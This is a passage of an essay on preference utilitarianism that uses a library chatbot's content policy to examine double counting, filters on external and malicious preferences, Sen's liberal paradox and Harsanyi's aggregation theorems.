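Cleo's position resembles that of Sarah in Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). Dworkin imagines a community that officially gives everyone's preferences equal weight, but where many people love Sarah and strongly prefer that her preferences count twice. If officials include these preferences in their calculations, Sarah will receive far more than she otherwise would, much as if the constitution had favoured her by name. Dworkin had earlier called this a form of double counting.

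The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that officials count everyone's preferences only once, Sarah's and her admirers' alike. If officials excluded the admirers' preferences about Sarah, he argued, they would be counting the admirers for less than everyone else. In the three-person case, Hart and Dworkin are both right about the arithmetic. The sum u₁ + u₂ + u₃ includes each person's utility exactly once, but when it is rewritten in terms of how well each person's own life goes, it counts Cleo's life twice. They disagree about whether equal weight should go to each person's utility or to how well each person's own life goes.

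Dworkin replied that Hart's complaint would be fair if preferences were like votes. Someone who votes for Sarah has used up their vote, so officials who discarded it would cheat them. But reporting an extra preference to a utilitarian doesn't weaken a person's other preferences. In the equations, Ada's own life keeps its full weight of 1 however much she cares about Cleo.

This reply depends on how people report their preferences. Suppose each person had one unit of weight to divide, and Ada and Ben each gave two thirds to themselves and a third to Cleo, while Cleo kept all of hers. The total would be ⅔v₁ + ⅔v₂ + 1⅔v₃. Cleo would still have an advantage, but it would come out of her friends' shares, and discarding their concern for her would leave each of them with only two thirds of a unit. The library's ratings partly work this way, since a reader who already gives Open a 10 for her own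 sake cannot raise her rating to reflect that her friend wants it too. Dworkin says that he meant double counting as a summary of his argument, and he bases the case for excluding such preferences on equality.

### Ng's case against counting pure concern

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng takes double counting more literally. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), he compares states of a two-person society. Person 1 cares only about his own welfare, by which Ng means happiness. Person 2's utility is her own welfare plus half of Person 1's.

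| State | Welfare of 1 | Welfare of 2 | Total welfare | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| z | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Person 2's concern is genuine, since she would choose z over x even though her own welfare would be 2 lower. But if only x and y are possible, Ng thinks x is clearly better. The worse-off person has 2 in both states, and the better-off person has 7 in x and 6 in y, so x should rank higher on any method that favours more welfare regardless of who has it. Total utility is higher in y only because it counts person 1's welfare one and a half times. Person 2 prefers x to y, by 8 to 5, even after allowing for her concern, yet she gets y if society counts that concern.

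When someone's happiness depends on how others are doing, Ng calls this "minding" and counts it. Suppose two people draw lots to decide which of them will die, and one has no close friends while the other has a large and loving family. Most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering by adding her relatives' grief to the harm she suffers herself. Ng uses "concerning" for caring that goes beyond any effect on one's own happiness, and wants to leave it out because the total already includes the other person's welfare in full.

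Some economists doubt that pure concern exists, because they think people who help others must be happier for it. Ng answers with a story about the Devil, who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget this world immediately, so you will feel neither guilt nor pride. Most people would press B, although A would make them happier, so at least some of their concern for others is not concern for their own feelings.

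### Concern as part of what people value

A preference utilitarian can reply that Ng has left out something people want. Nobody complains of double counting when 40 readers all want Open, even though the same policy satisfies them all. Likewise, if Ada and Cleo both want Cleo to recover from an illness, Cleo's recovery satisfies two people. Ng's result for x and y also looks less odd from this point of view. Person 2 prefers x by 3 points and person 1 prefers y by 4. Because person 2 cares about person 1, she has less to lose from y, all things considered, and a society that wants to satisfy her preferences should count her preference for x as 3 points.

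Concern for others is also hard to remove without distorting a person's other aims. Voorhoeve argues that a deep friendship includes wanting to keep caring about one's friend, and that someone committed to ending world poverty wants to keep that commitment. These attachments give people's lives direction. If we removed pure concern from the preferences of someone who pressed the Devil's button B, we would have to record her as preferring A, which she would reject with horror.

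Ng can accept all this and still say that her concern adds nothing to the total, because the total already includes everyone she saved. This answer depends on Ng's belief that only happiness, and not the satisfaction of preferences, has value in itself. If so, Ada gains nothing from Cleo's recovery unless it affects how Ada feels. But anyone who believes this has given up preference utilitarianism, as Ng openly recommends. Those who think that preferences matter in themselves need some other reason to treat Ada's concern for Cleo differently from her wish for a longer holiday.

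Even on Ng's own terms, the argument applies only when the total already gives full weight to the people someone is concerned about. In the library it may not. One member favoured Warn for the sake of young teenagers. If nobody asked the teenagers or appointed anyone to represent them, her concern may be the only way their welfare enters the ratings, so excluding it could leave them uncounted. Her concern would also be hard to separate from her other reasons, since Ng grants that minding and pure concern usually come together. A mother who gives Warn a 10 could hardly say how many of the points are for her own peace of mind and how many are for her son.

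Mr A's wish that Ms B should not read the book doesn't repeat anything she wants for herself, so counting both would not count her preferences twice. A librarian who thinks his wish should carry no weight needs a reason other than double counting.

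## Leaving out hostile and intrusive preferences

Suppose the librarian learns that the ratings from the 35 people reflect only what they want others to read, not what they want on their own screens. If the librarian removes those ratings, Open still has 400 points, but Warn falls from 365 to 330 and Block from 550 to 200, so Open wins instead of Block. Removing 16 people's ratings would be enough to change the result, because each removal takes ten points from Block and none from Open.

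A filter on preferences can therefore change the result as easily as a new aggregation rule, and it needs just as good a justification. Dworkin justified his filter by appealing to equality, and Harsanyi justified his by appealing to goodwill. The political theorist Robert Goodin hoped to find most of the justification in people's own preferences.

### Equality

Dworkin thinks utilitarianism appeals to people because it counts everyone's wishes equally. He imagines a white applicant to a law school that excludes black people. The applicant may favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. If officials count the external preference, a black applicant's prospects depend on how much other people respect him, not only on how many others want the place. Dworkin concludes that counting external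 preferences destroys the equality that made it fair to count preferences at all.

Dworkin also considers a Nazi who wants Jews to get less of what they prefer, just because they are Jews. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences have equal weight, so they must think the Nazi's view is false and try to defeat it. He argues that they can't consistently also treat it as one more preference to satisfy.

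The law professor Howard Chang accepts much of Dworkin's conclusion but doubts that there is a contradiction. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) points out that utilitarians can argue against a political theory and still count the wishes of people who believe it. They would then be sacrificing some people's interests to a theory they think false, which is awkward but not inconsistent. Dworkin's argument also excludes too much. Someone who wants society to follow Rawls's egalitarian principles of justice holds a rival to utilitarianism too, so her wish would have to be left out along with the Nazi's.

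In a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*, Hart attacked the link between external preferences and contempt. A majority that restricts a minority's freedom may think the minority mistaken or sinful without thinking them inferior, and may even act out of concern for them. The minority's preferences counted equally and lost because they were outnumbered. Hart thinks that if a hostile external preference is objectionable, it is because of its content and not because it is about someone else. He also points out that people may want to suppress speech because it threatens their own prosperity. That is a personal preference, so Dworkin's filter would not protect the speaker from it.

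Hart's best example is England's 1967 reform of its law on homosexuality. He thinks the reform may well have depended on heterosexuals who wanted other people to be free. A filter on all external preferences would have removed their support as well as the opposition.

The same thing could happen in the library, because the 40 may want Open partly for other readers' sake. If just two of the ten points that each of them gives Open express a wish that others should be free to ask, filtering everyone's preferences reduces Open's total to 320, and Warn wins with 330. A librarian who filters only the preferences of the 35 is taking the side of the 40 rather than applying Dworkin's principle.

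Chang also thinks Dworkin discards some preferences about people's own lives that ought to count. Dworkin would ignore an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on a view about what others should have. A planner who ignored such wishes would have a reason to make ascetics consume more and environmentalists spend less time recycling. Chang would count a preference about one's own life even when it comes from a moral belief. On this view, a woman who avoids explicit passages for religious reasons keeps whatever points she gives Block for the sake of her own screen, and loses only those that concern her neighbours' screens.

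### Goodwill

In his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi starts from the claim that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. No amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. Harsanyi therefore leaves preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice out of the total, even when the person who has them is well informed and reasoning carefully. In his view, the sadist is still a member of the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality.

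This exclusion fits uneasily with Harsanyi's principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. He could reply that cruelty may be good for the sadist without giving anyone else a reason to satisfy the sadist's preference for it. But then the total of the remaining preferences no longer measures how well people's lives go by their own standards, and a preference utilitarian has to explain why we should maximise it.

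The philosopher J. J. C. Smart preferred to count everything. He held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we dislike sadism because sadists do harm, which the total already includes. But the pleasure can still outweigh the harm if enough people share it. If an act of cruelty harms the victim by 1,000 units and benefits each spectator by 1, it raises the total once there are 1,001 spectators. Hare's reply about the Nazis, that nobody has so intense a desire, doesn't help, because many weak desires can together outweigh the harm. Harsanyi makes this point in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). Chang adds that discounting such preferences is not enough. If the spectators' pleasure counts at a tenth of its strength, a crowd ten times larger still outweighs the harm.

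It can be hard to tell which preferences are hostile. A worker who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same job may be envious, want fair treatment, or both. Harsanyi notes that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson wanted morality to respect only legitimate interests, but concedes that Nelson never gave a clear criterion for them. Harsanyi thinks a satisfactory criterion would be a major advance for utilitarianism, but he does not offer one in that chapter.

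In 1982 Harsanyi still counted kindly external preferences, including people's partiality towards their family and friends. Chang reports that in a 1988 chapter Harsanyi instead endorsed Dworkin's view that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

Harsanyi's two positions can lead to different outcomes for the library. Many of the 35 may bear their neighbours no malice and believe they are protecting them. If none of the 35 is malicious, the earlier filter keeps every rating and Block wins with 550. The later filter removes the ratings of the 35, so Open wins unless the 40 also lose points. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill supports only the earlier filter. If I have goodwill towards a mother, her wish for her son to recover gives me a reason to help him. Discarding her wish would require another premise, such as Dworkin's claim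 about equality or Ng's claim about double counting.

### Laundering

*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) distinguishes filtering the inputs to a collective decision from filtering its outputs. A constitutional right usually filters outputs. For example, officials may count the majority's dislike of a religion, but the right stops them from banning that religion. Goodin prefers to filter inputs, which he calls laundering preferences, because he thinks a state that counts a wish to humiliate people disrespects them even if it never acts on the wish. He looks for grounds for this filtering that someone who cares only about preferences could accept.

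One of these grounds is a bargain people might make, in which each gives up their meddlesome preferences on condition that everyone else does the same. If I want to stop you reading novels and you want to stop me attending sermons, we may both do better by dropping our objections. But if nobody objects to anything the 35 read, the 35 would be giving up their block and getting nothing in return.

Goodin bases another argument for excluding hostile preferences on Hegel's account of the master and the slave. A master who treats his slave as a thing gets no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, since a thing's recognition is worthless. Goodin argues that a sadist, similarly, finds kicking a man more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist's own preferences imply that public policy should respect that dignity. The argument is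 ingenious, but it shows only that the sadist needs victims whom other people respect, not that he wants anyone to protect them from him.

Goodin also thinks people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. He cites research on village meetings in Thailand, where villagers' votes on public works differed considerably from how they had said they would vote. Their concern for the community became more important as the discussion went on.

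This kind of laundering does almost the opposite of Dworkin's. The meetings brought out public-spirited preferences and suppressed selfish ones, whereas Dworkin would keep the selfish ones and discard a villager's wish for a well that only her neighbours will use. A library that followed Dworkin would likewise ignore the wish of a member who never borrows a book but wants the town's children to have a good library. Many people think such civic preferences most deserve to count in public decisions.

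### Whether preferences can supply the filter

Sen gives an example in which two changes have the same effects on two people's utilities. In one, an egalitarian government moves wealth from the richer person to the poorer. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Anyone who thinks the transfer is better must be relying on something other than the amounts of utility. Goodin replies that the reasons why people want things are still information about their preferences, so a utilitarian may use them. He is right that the information is available, but a utilitarian also needs a standard for judging motives before discounting a preference because it is cruel.

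The library might try to get that standard from people's preferences too, by asking its hundred stakeholders whether to count the ratings of the 35. Dropping those ratings would change the result from Block to Open. The 40 would gain, while the 35 and the other 25, who rate Block at 8 and Open at 0, would lose. If everyone votes for the result they prefer, the library keeps the ratings by 60 to 40. The librarian could object that the 35 are again trying to control what other people read, and discard their votes as well. The vote would then be 40 to 25 for dropping the ratings, but only because the librarian had already applied the filter that the vote was supposed to decide on.

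Letting each person filter their own preferences is more promising. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has sketched how an AI system might build a single utility function from one person's many inconsistent preferences. The system weights each preference by its intensity, then adjusts the result using the person's preferences about their preferences. In many cases, a preference the person disowns could end up with a weight of zero. One of the 35 might feel disgusted by his neighbours' novels but wish he could mind his own business. His ten points for Block would then disappear because he disowns the preference behind them.

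However, some people endorse their malice. A committed racist may think hatred is a duty and be ashamed of any pity he feels. If the system follows his higher-order preferences, it will keep the hatred and remove the pity. Something similar could happen to decent people with bad principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a man escape from slavery while believing that this is wicked, and is ashamed that he can't bring himself to turn the man in. A filter based on Huck's higher-order preference would remove his desire to help the man.

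When a commenter objected that many people have terrible preferences about preferences, Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That would help Huck, but not if someone's ordinary preferences were malicious too. A designer would also have to judge which higher-order preferences were terrible, and couldn't determine that from the person's own preferences. Self-filtering is still worthwhile for people who regret their hostility, because it follows their own judgement, but it doesn't protect others from people who have no such regret.

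Goodin admits that we may want to launder preferences more thoroughly than his internal grounds allow, and that we would then have to appeal to ideals. I think he is right, but this weakens preference-based ethics less than it seems to. Dworkin and Harsanyi both use a moral standard that people need not prefer, but each takes it from his own account of why preferences count.

Someone who accepts that account needs no further premise to justify the filter. But different accounts lead to different filters. Hare's argument from putting oneself in everyone's place excludes nothing, since taking someone's place means taking on all their desires. An account based on goodwill excludes malicious preferences, and one based on equality, as Dworkin understands it, excludes every external preference. The librarian can't choose among these filters without first deciding why the 35 have a claim on the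 library.

### Two readers and one book

Filtering can also conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires a collective ranking to put one option above another whenever everyone prefers it. In 1970 Sen proved that even a very small amount of personal liberty can do so. His example completes the story of Mr A and the book he wants to keep from Ms B. Ms B would enjoy the book, but would like it even better if Mr A had to read it. There is one copy, so there are three possibilities:

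| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Nobody reads it | A reads it | B reads it |
| Ms B | A reads it | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

Minimal liberty, as Sen defines it, requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options whose collective ranking follows their own preference. Here each person decides whether to read the book if the alternative is that nobody does. Mr A's liberty therefore puts "nobody" above "A reads it", and Ms B's puts "B reads it" above "nobody". But both of them prefer "A reads it" to "B reads it", so the Pareto principle ranks those two in that order. The result is a cycle:

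nobody > A reads it > B reads it > nobody

Whichever outcome the library chooses, another one ranks above it.

The proof doesn't depend on the details of the story. Suppose one person decides between x and y, and another between z and w. The first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, the second ranks them y, z, w, x, and everyone else also prefers w to x and y to z. Liberty requires ranking x above y and z above w, while the Pareto principle requires ranking y above z and w above x. Together they give the cycle x > y > z > w > x. If the two pairs share an option, three options are enough, as in the book example. So no rule that accepts every possible combination of preferences can guarantee both liberties, follow the Pareto principle and always avoid cycles.

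Sen himself gives up the Pareto principle as a universal rule. Sen and Williams suggest that Mr A's desire about his own reading might matter more than his desire about Ms B's. A filter on external preferences goes further, ignoring desires about other people's reading entirely. That leaves Mr A preferring not to read the book and Ms B preferring to read it, so letting her read it satisfies them both. In the same collection, the economist James Mirrlees similarly proposes ignoring some effects on Mr A if he could simply decide not to be unhappy about Ms B's reading. Another economist, Peter Hammond, revises people's utilities to take account of rights, and acknowledges that the revised utilities may have little to do with what people prefer.

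If intrusive preferences are filtered out, Ms B reads the book, although both of them would rather Mr A did. This violates the Pareto principle, which is a serious problem for a preference utilitarian because Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding preferences up, also assumes that principle.

Chang tries to keep both liberty and the Pareto principle by letting people give up their rights. Mr A could agree to read the book if Ms B agreed not to, and both would prefer the outcome. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because Mr A would be tempted to skip pages and Ms B to find another copy, and somebody would have to monitor what they read in private. Chang extends the idea to fairness in general, giving the Pareto principle priority and applying principles of fairness only where people's preferences conflict. This would leave the librarian free to filter, since the hundred stakeholders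 don't unanimously prefer any policy to another.

### Filters for machines

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain about these preferences and learn about them from people's behaviour. But Russell notes that real people can be nasty, and suggests that machines should "zero out" negative altruism, such as sadism, pride and envy.

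In the model of mutual concern, this means replacing every negative weight with zero. If Ada and Ben each put a weight of −1 on Cleo, the total changes from v₁ + v₂ − v₃ to v₁ + v₂ + v₃, and harming her no longer raises the total that the machine maximises. Positive weights stay as they are, so Russell's rule is closer to Harsanyi's earlier filter than to Dworkin's. The rule also doesn't remove intrusive preferences that involve no ill will. If the 35 want Block because they think explicit novels are bad for their neighbours, there is no negative weight to remove, so Block still wins.

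To apply any of these filters, a machine would have to know which part of a preference is external, and ordinary comparison data do not show this. An annotator who sees two responses and picks one reveals only which response they prefer overall. Write the annotator's utility as a personal part *p* plus an external part *e*. The choice between responses 1 and 2 then depends on

(p₁ − p₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

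One annotator may prefer a refusal by 10 points because she dislikes explicit passages. Another may prefer it by 10 points because he dislikes the thought of his neighbours reading them. A third may have both reasons, worth 5 points each. All three will make the same choice. Even if annotators choose somewhat randomly, so that more comparisons reveal the size of the total preference, those comparisons will never show how much of it comes from each reason.

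It could help if the library asked members to set separate policies for their own screens and for other people's. A member who wants a block on other people's screens, even when her own stays the same, has an external preference. The librarian would then need to ask about her motive, since she might be protecting a young son or punishing a neighbour she dislikes. Once members learned that the library discards external preferences, they would have a reason to present them as personal ones. A man could say, perhaps truthfully, that it distresses him to belong to a library that discusses such books.

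Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are often entangled. A white man may want white company for himself, but only because he is prejudiced against black people. As Hart explains in the essay that Nino reprinted, Dworkin thought it would often be impossible to separate the two in a vote. Dworkin therefore proposed to protect certain liberties with rights wherever external preferences were likely to decide a vote against them. Hart found it paradoxical that on this argument people would have fewer rights as their society became more tolerant. He thought some liberties deserve protection because of their importance in human life, whatever other people prefer. A library that agreed with him could let adults ask about any lawful book without examining anyone's motives, but it would be relying on the value of that freedom rather than on the ratings.

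## Harsanyi's arguments for adding preferences up

Whichever preferences the library decides to count, it still needs a reason to add them up. For a long time, utilitarians didn't give one. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Hare also took summing for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. In the 1950s Harsanyi offered two separate arguments for it, both starting from how people choose between lotteries.

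### The aggregation theorem

The better-known argument comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes, such as the library's policies, and has three premises:

1. Each individual's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
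3. Society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Economists call this Pareto Indifference.

Harsanyi took "society's preferences" to be the ranking that one actual person reaches when judging morally, so they need not belong to a collective mind. In the library case, they are the librarian's. The axioms include completeness, transitivity, and two conditions about gambles. Continuity means that if someone ranks Open above Warn and Warn above Block, some gamble between Open and Block is exactly as good to them as Warn. Independence means that someone who prefers Open to Warn also prefers a coin toss between Open and Block to a coin toss between Warn and Block.

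Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the individuals' expected-utility functions and W for society's. If the premises hold, there are fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The constant b doesn't affect the ranking, so society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

None of the premises refers to addition, but they rule out other rules, such as adding the square roots of people's utilities in order to favour the badly off. Suppose a town can either give everyone a utility of 4 for certain or take a gamble that gives everyone 16 with a one-in-four chance and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is also 4, so everyone is indifferent. But the square-root rule values the certain option at 2 per person and the gamble at only 1, a quarter of the square root of 16, so society would prefer the certain option even though nobody in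 it does.

### A proof with four policies

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and later economists published many replacements. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give one that needs little more than a table of utilities. To follow it in the library, treat each group as a single individual and add a fourth policy, Refer, under which the assistant passes the reader on to a human librarian:

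| Group | Open | Warn | Block | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| The 35 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| The 25 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the librarian's own utilities are 20 for Open, 15 for Warn and 18 for Block. We want weights x, y and z for the three groups that reproduce these numbers:

- Open: 10x = 20
- Warn: 2x + y + 10z = 15
- Block: 10y + 8z = 18

The solution is x = 2, y = 1 and z = 1. Because the groups' ratings differ so much, the equations would have a solution for any three numbers the librarian started with, so requiring a weighted sum does not yet restrict those numbers.

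Refer is the first option for which the premises matter. Every group rates it halfway between Open and Block, so every group is indifferent between Refer and a coin toss between those two. Pareto Indifference requires the librarian to be indifferent too. Because the librarian also satisfies the expected-utility axioms, the toss is worth the average of 20 and 18, so Refer must be worth 19. The weighted sum is also 19 (2 × 5 + 5 + 4).

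The same method works for a longer list of outcomes. We first pick enough outcomes that the equations have a solution whatever society's utilities are. Like Refer, each remaining outcome then appears in some pair of lotteries between which everyone is indifferent. Society must also be indifferent between them, so its utility for that outcome must equal the weighted sum.

### How little the weights have to satisfy

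Pareto Indifference allows negative weights. A librarian who always wanted the opposite of what everyone else wanted would satisfy it, because she would still be indifferent whenever everyone else was. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, explain that two further conditions together make the weights positive and fix their ratios. Strong Pareto requires society to rank one lottery at least as high as another if everyone does, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers it. Independent Prospects requires that, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent.

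The library's four policies don't satisfy Independent Prospects, because whenever two of the groups are indifferent between two lotteries over the policies, so is the third. Several sets of weights therefore produce the same ranking. A fifth policy that was like Warn, except that the 40 could switch off the notices, would solve this if the other groups were indifferent between it and Warn.

But even positive, unique weights can take almost any values. Suppose three librarians give the groups slightly different total weights:

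| Weights for the 40, the 35 and the 25 | Open | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 18, 35 | 470 | 462 | 460 |
| 46, 18, 36 | 460 | 470 | 468 |
| 46, 19, 35 | 460 | 461 | 470 |

All three librarians satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, yet each picks a different policy. The theorem supports adding preferences up, but not Block's earlier total of 550 points, which also depended on giving each person's ratings equal weight. A weight's meaning depends on the rating scale: if the 35 had used a scale from 0 to 5, the librarian would have to double their weight to keep the same ranking. Finding the right weights requires a way to compare different people's preferences, which the theorem does not provide.

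### Choosing as if one could be anyone

Harsanyi's other argument, published in 1953, does lead to equal weights. He considers what an impartial observer would choose with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society, with that person's preferences and circumstances. He assumes that the observer satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and that an observer who was certain to become a particular person would rank lotteries exactly as that person does.

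In the library, the observer has a 40 per cent chance of being one of the 40, and the chances for the other groups likewise match their sizes. If the observer accepts the ratings as they stand, each policy is worth its average rating, so Block comes first with 5.5, just as it does for a utilitarian. The arithmetic is the same as for Hare's librarian, who lived every life in turn instead of getting one at random.

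Rawls thought that people in this position shouldn't gamble when choosing the basic institutions of their society. In his version, they know less about their prospects and choose principles that make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Applied to the ratings, that reasoning favours Warn, which lowers the total by 185 points. Harsanyi thought such an extreme rule would have extreme results, and he would surely have counted this loss as an example. However, Rawls had constitutions in mind, and under a constitution the worst position can be far worse than receiving an unwanted notice about a novel.

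A more direct difficulty for Harsanyi's argument is where the observer's numbers come from. An observer might think that whatever happens to the 40 matters twice as much to them, and so value their lives at 20, 4 and 0. If certain of being one of the 40, this observer would still rank every lottery as they do. But Open is now worth 8 and Block still 5.5, so the observer chooses Open. The thought experiment has replaced a comparison between people with one person's comparison between possible lives, and two observers can make that comparison differently.

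Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, responds to a related criticism by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik of treating one's own identity as a risk. Hammond lets the observer choose their probability of becoming each person. These choices would reveal the observer's comparisons, since someone who cared more about being one of the 40 under Open would give up more to raise that probability. But the comparisons would still be that observer's own, and the 35 could ask why they should accept them.

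### When a coin toss seems better

Suppose Ada and Ben want the library's last ticket to a novelist's talk equally badly, and the librarian is indifferent between giving it to either. A coin toss is worth

½ × W(Ada gets it) + ½ × W(Ben gets it)

to the librarian. Since the two outcomes have the same value, the toss has that value as well. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the toss can be better, because it gives both claimants a chance. If so, society's preferences should violate independence, even if each individual's preferences satisfy it.

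One rule that fits Diamond's view takes the square root of each person's expected utility and then adds the results. If the ticket is worth 1 to whoever gets it, giving it to Ada scores 1, while the toss scores about 1.41, twice the square root of a half. Unlike the earlier square-root rule, this one respects everyone's indifference between gambles, but society's preferences no longer satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

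Harsanyi's defenders can reply that losing a fair toss and never having had a chance are different outcomes for Ben, and that he may resent only the second. If the librarian gives the two outcomes different utilities, preferring the toss violates no axiom. I think this answers the objection when Ben does mind. If neither claimant cares how the ticket is allocated, everyone is indifferent between Ada's winning it in a toss and her getting it outright, so Pareto Indifference requires the librarian to be indifferent as well. Someone who thinks Ben deserved a chance anyway must reject Pareto Indifference too, and with it the idea that only preferences matter.

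Diamond's objection matters for chatbots because it might be fairer for them to vary their answers to controversial questions, as Conitzer and colleagues suggested. A weighted sum never ranks a lottery above the best policy in it. Suppose the library's assistant followed each policy in proportion to how many people rank it first: Open 40 per cent of the time, Block 35 and Warn 25. The expected total would be about 444 points, compared with 550 if it always followed Block. Every group would sometimes get its favourite policy, but a utilitarian can count that as a gain only if people prefer this arrangement.

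### Whether the weighted sum is utilitarianism

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. The economist John Weymark later formalized the objection. They argue that a utility function in expected utility theory represents only how a person ranks lotteries, and that nothing shows its numbers measure how well off the person is.

Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the problem by supposing that a person's real well-being is the cube of their expected-utility number. Say that one policy gives Ada 4 and Ben 1, while another gives them 3 each:

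| | Sum of expected utilities | Sum of well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Ada 4, Ben 1 | 5 | 64 + 1 = 65 |
| Ada 3, Ben 3 | 6 | 27 + 27 = 54 |

A society that satisfied Harsanyi's premises with equal weights would choose the equal policy, whereas a utilitarian who added up well-being would choose the unequal one. Harsanyi's society in effect adds up the cube roots of people's well-being, which favours the worse off.

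An undated essay called *Harsanyi's trick* makes a similar point about ranking trips partly by how remote they are. Remoteness could be measured in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, where each extra kilometre counts for less the further one has already gone. A ranking can't depend linearly on both measures, so it would be odd if logic alone told us which to use. The premises about lotteries select the scale, and critics can ask whether attitudes to risk should determine that choice.

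Greaves replies that the critics assume "well-being" had a more precise meaning than it did. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but they had no precise scale on which a gain from 2 to 3 equalled a gain from 7 to 8. If that is right, there was no settled quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with expected utility. He gave a vague term a precise meaning and then showed that, on this meaning, one should add up people's well-being. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup" and tentatively concludes that the older utilitarians' usage was indeterminate in this way. Her defence covers the scale within one person's life but leaves aside how to compare one person's scale with another's.

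The reply works better for a preference utilitarian than for someone who believes in measurable pleasure, because choices between gambles at least reveal something about preferences. But those choices also depend on how the person feels about risk. The 25 rate Block at 8 because they would exchange it for a gamble on Warn only if the chance of Warn was above 80 per cent. A bolder person who felt the same about the policies might accept any chance above 60 per cent, and so rate Block at 6. Harsanyi's method treats this as a difference in how much they want Block. Anyone who thinks it is only a difference in boldness needs another way to measure strength of preference.

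The choice of scale for comparing people's utilities can also change the rule for combining them. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives Harsanyi's weighted sum as a special case of a broader utilitarian theory. With a different way of comparing utilities, the same theory requires society to maximise the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them.

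### People who can't decide, and people who care about others

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, relax the premises about individuals by dropping completeness, so a person can be unable to compare two policies. They represent such a person by a set of utility functions. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

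Suppose some members think Warn is better than Open and the rest can't decide. The usual Pareto principle does not apply, because not everyone prefers Warn. But nobody thinks Open is at least as good as Warn, and Kurata and Nakamura require society not to think so either. They also assume that everyone is certain about at least one pair of outcomes and ranks it the same way. Under these conditions, they prove that whichever utility function we take from each person's set, some weighted sum of those functions must be in society's set.

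Preferences can therefore still be added up, but society may end up with many weighted sums and have a definite view only where they all agree. This respects people's indecision but leaves an assistant without an answer in some of the cases where it needs one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds a worse result when people are also unsure of the probabilities. Respecting reserved judgment in the same way can then force society to adopt one person's tastes and ignore everyone else's, even if they all consider the same probabilities possible.

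*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) gives up strong Pareto because people care about one another. It uses geometric means to construct social utility from the parts of people's utilities that concern their own lives. In an example with three people, social utility counts one person's own life in full and the other two at half. No non-negative weights on the three people's full utilities can produce that result, so by Harsanyi's theorem social utility must sometimes violate strong Pareto. A library that filters out external preferences can likewise apply the theorem only to the preferences that remain.

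### Two duellists who both expect to win

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, consider what happens when people don't, and their best-known example is a duel. Let each man value winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, then each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1

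from the duel, and both prefer to fight. The Pareto principle tells society to let them. Yet one of them will win and the other will lose, so the total will be −4 whoever turns out to be right.

The conflict is general. Fleurbaey and colleagues report that everyone must hold the same probabilities if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, society obeys strong Pareto, and people's tastes are sufficiently varied. People hold different probabilities, so at least one of these conditions must fail.

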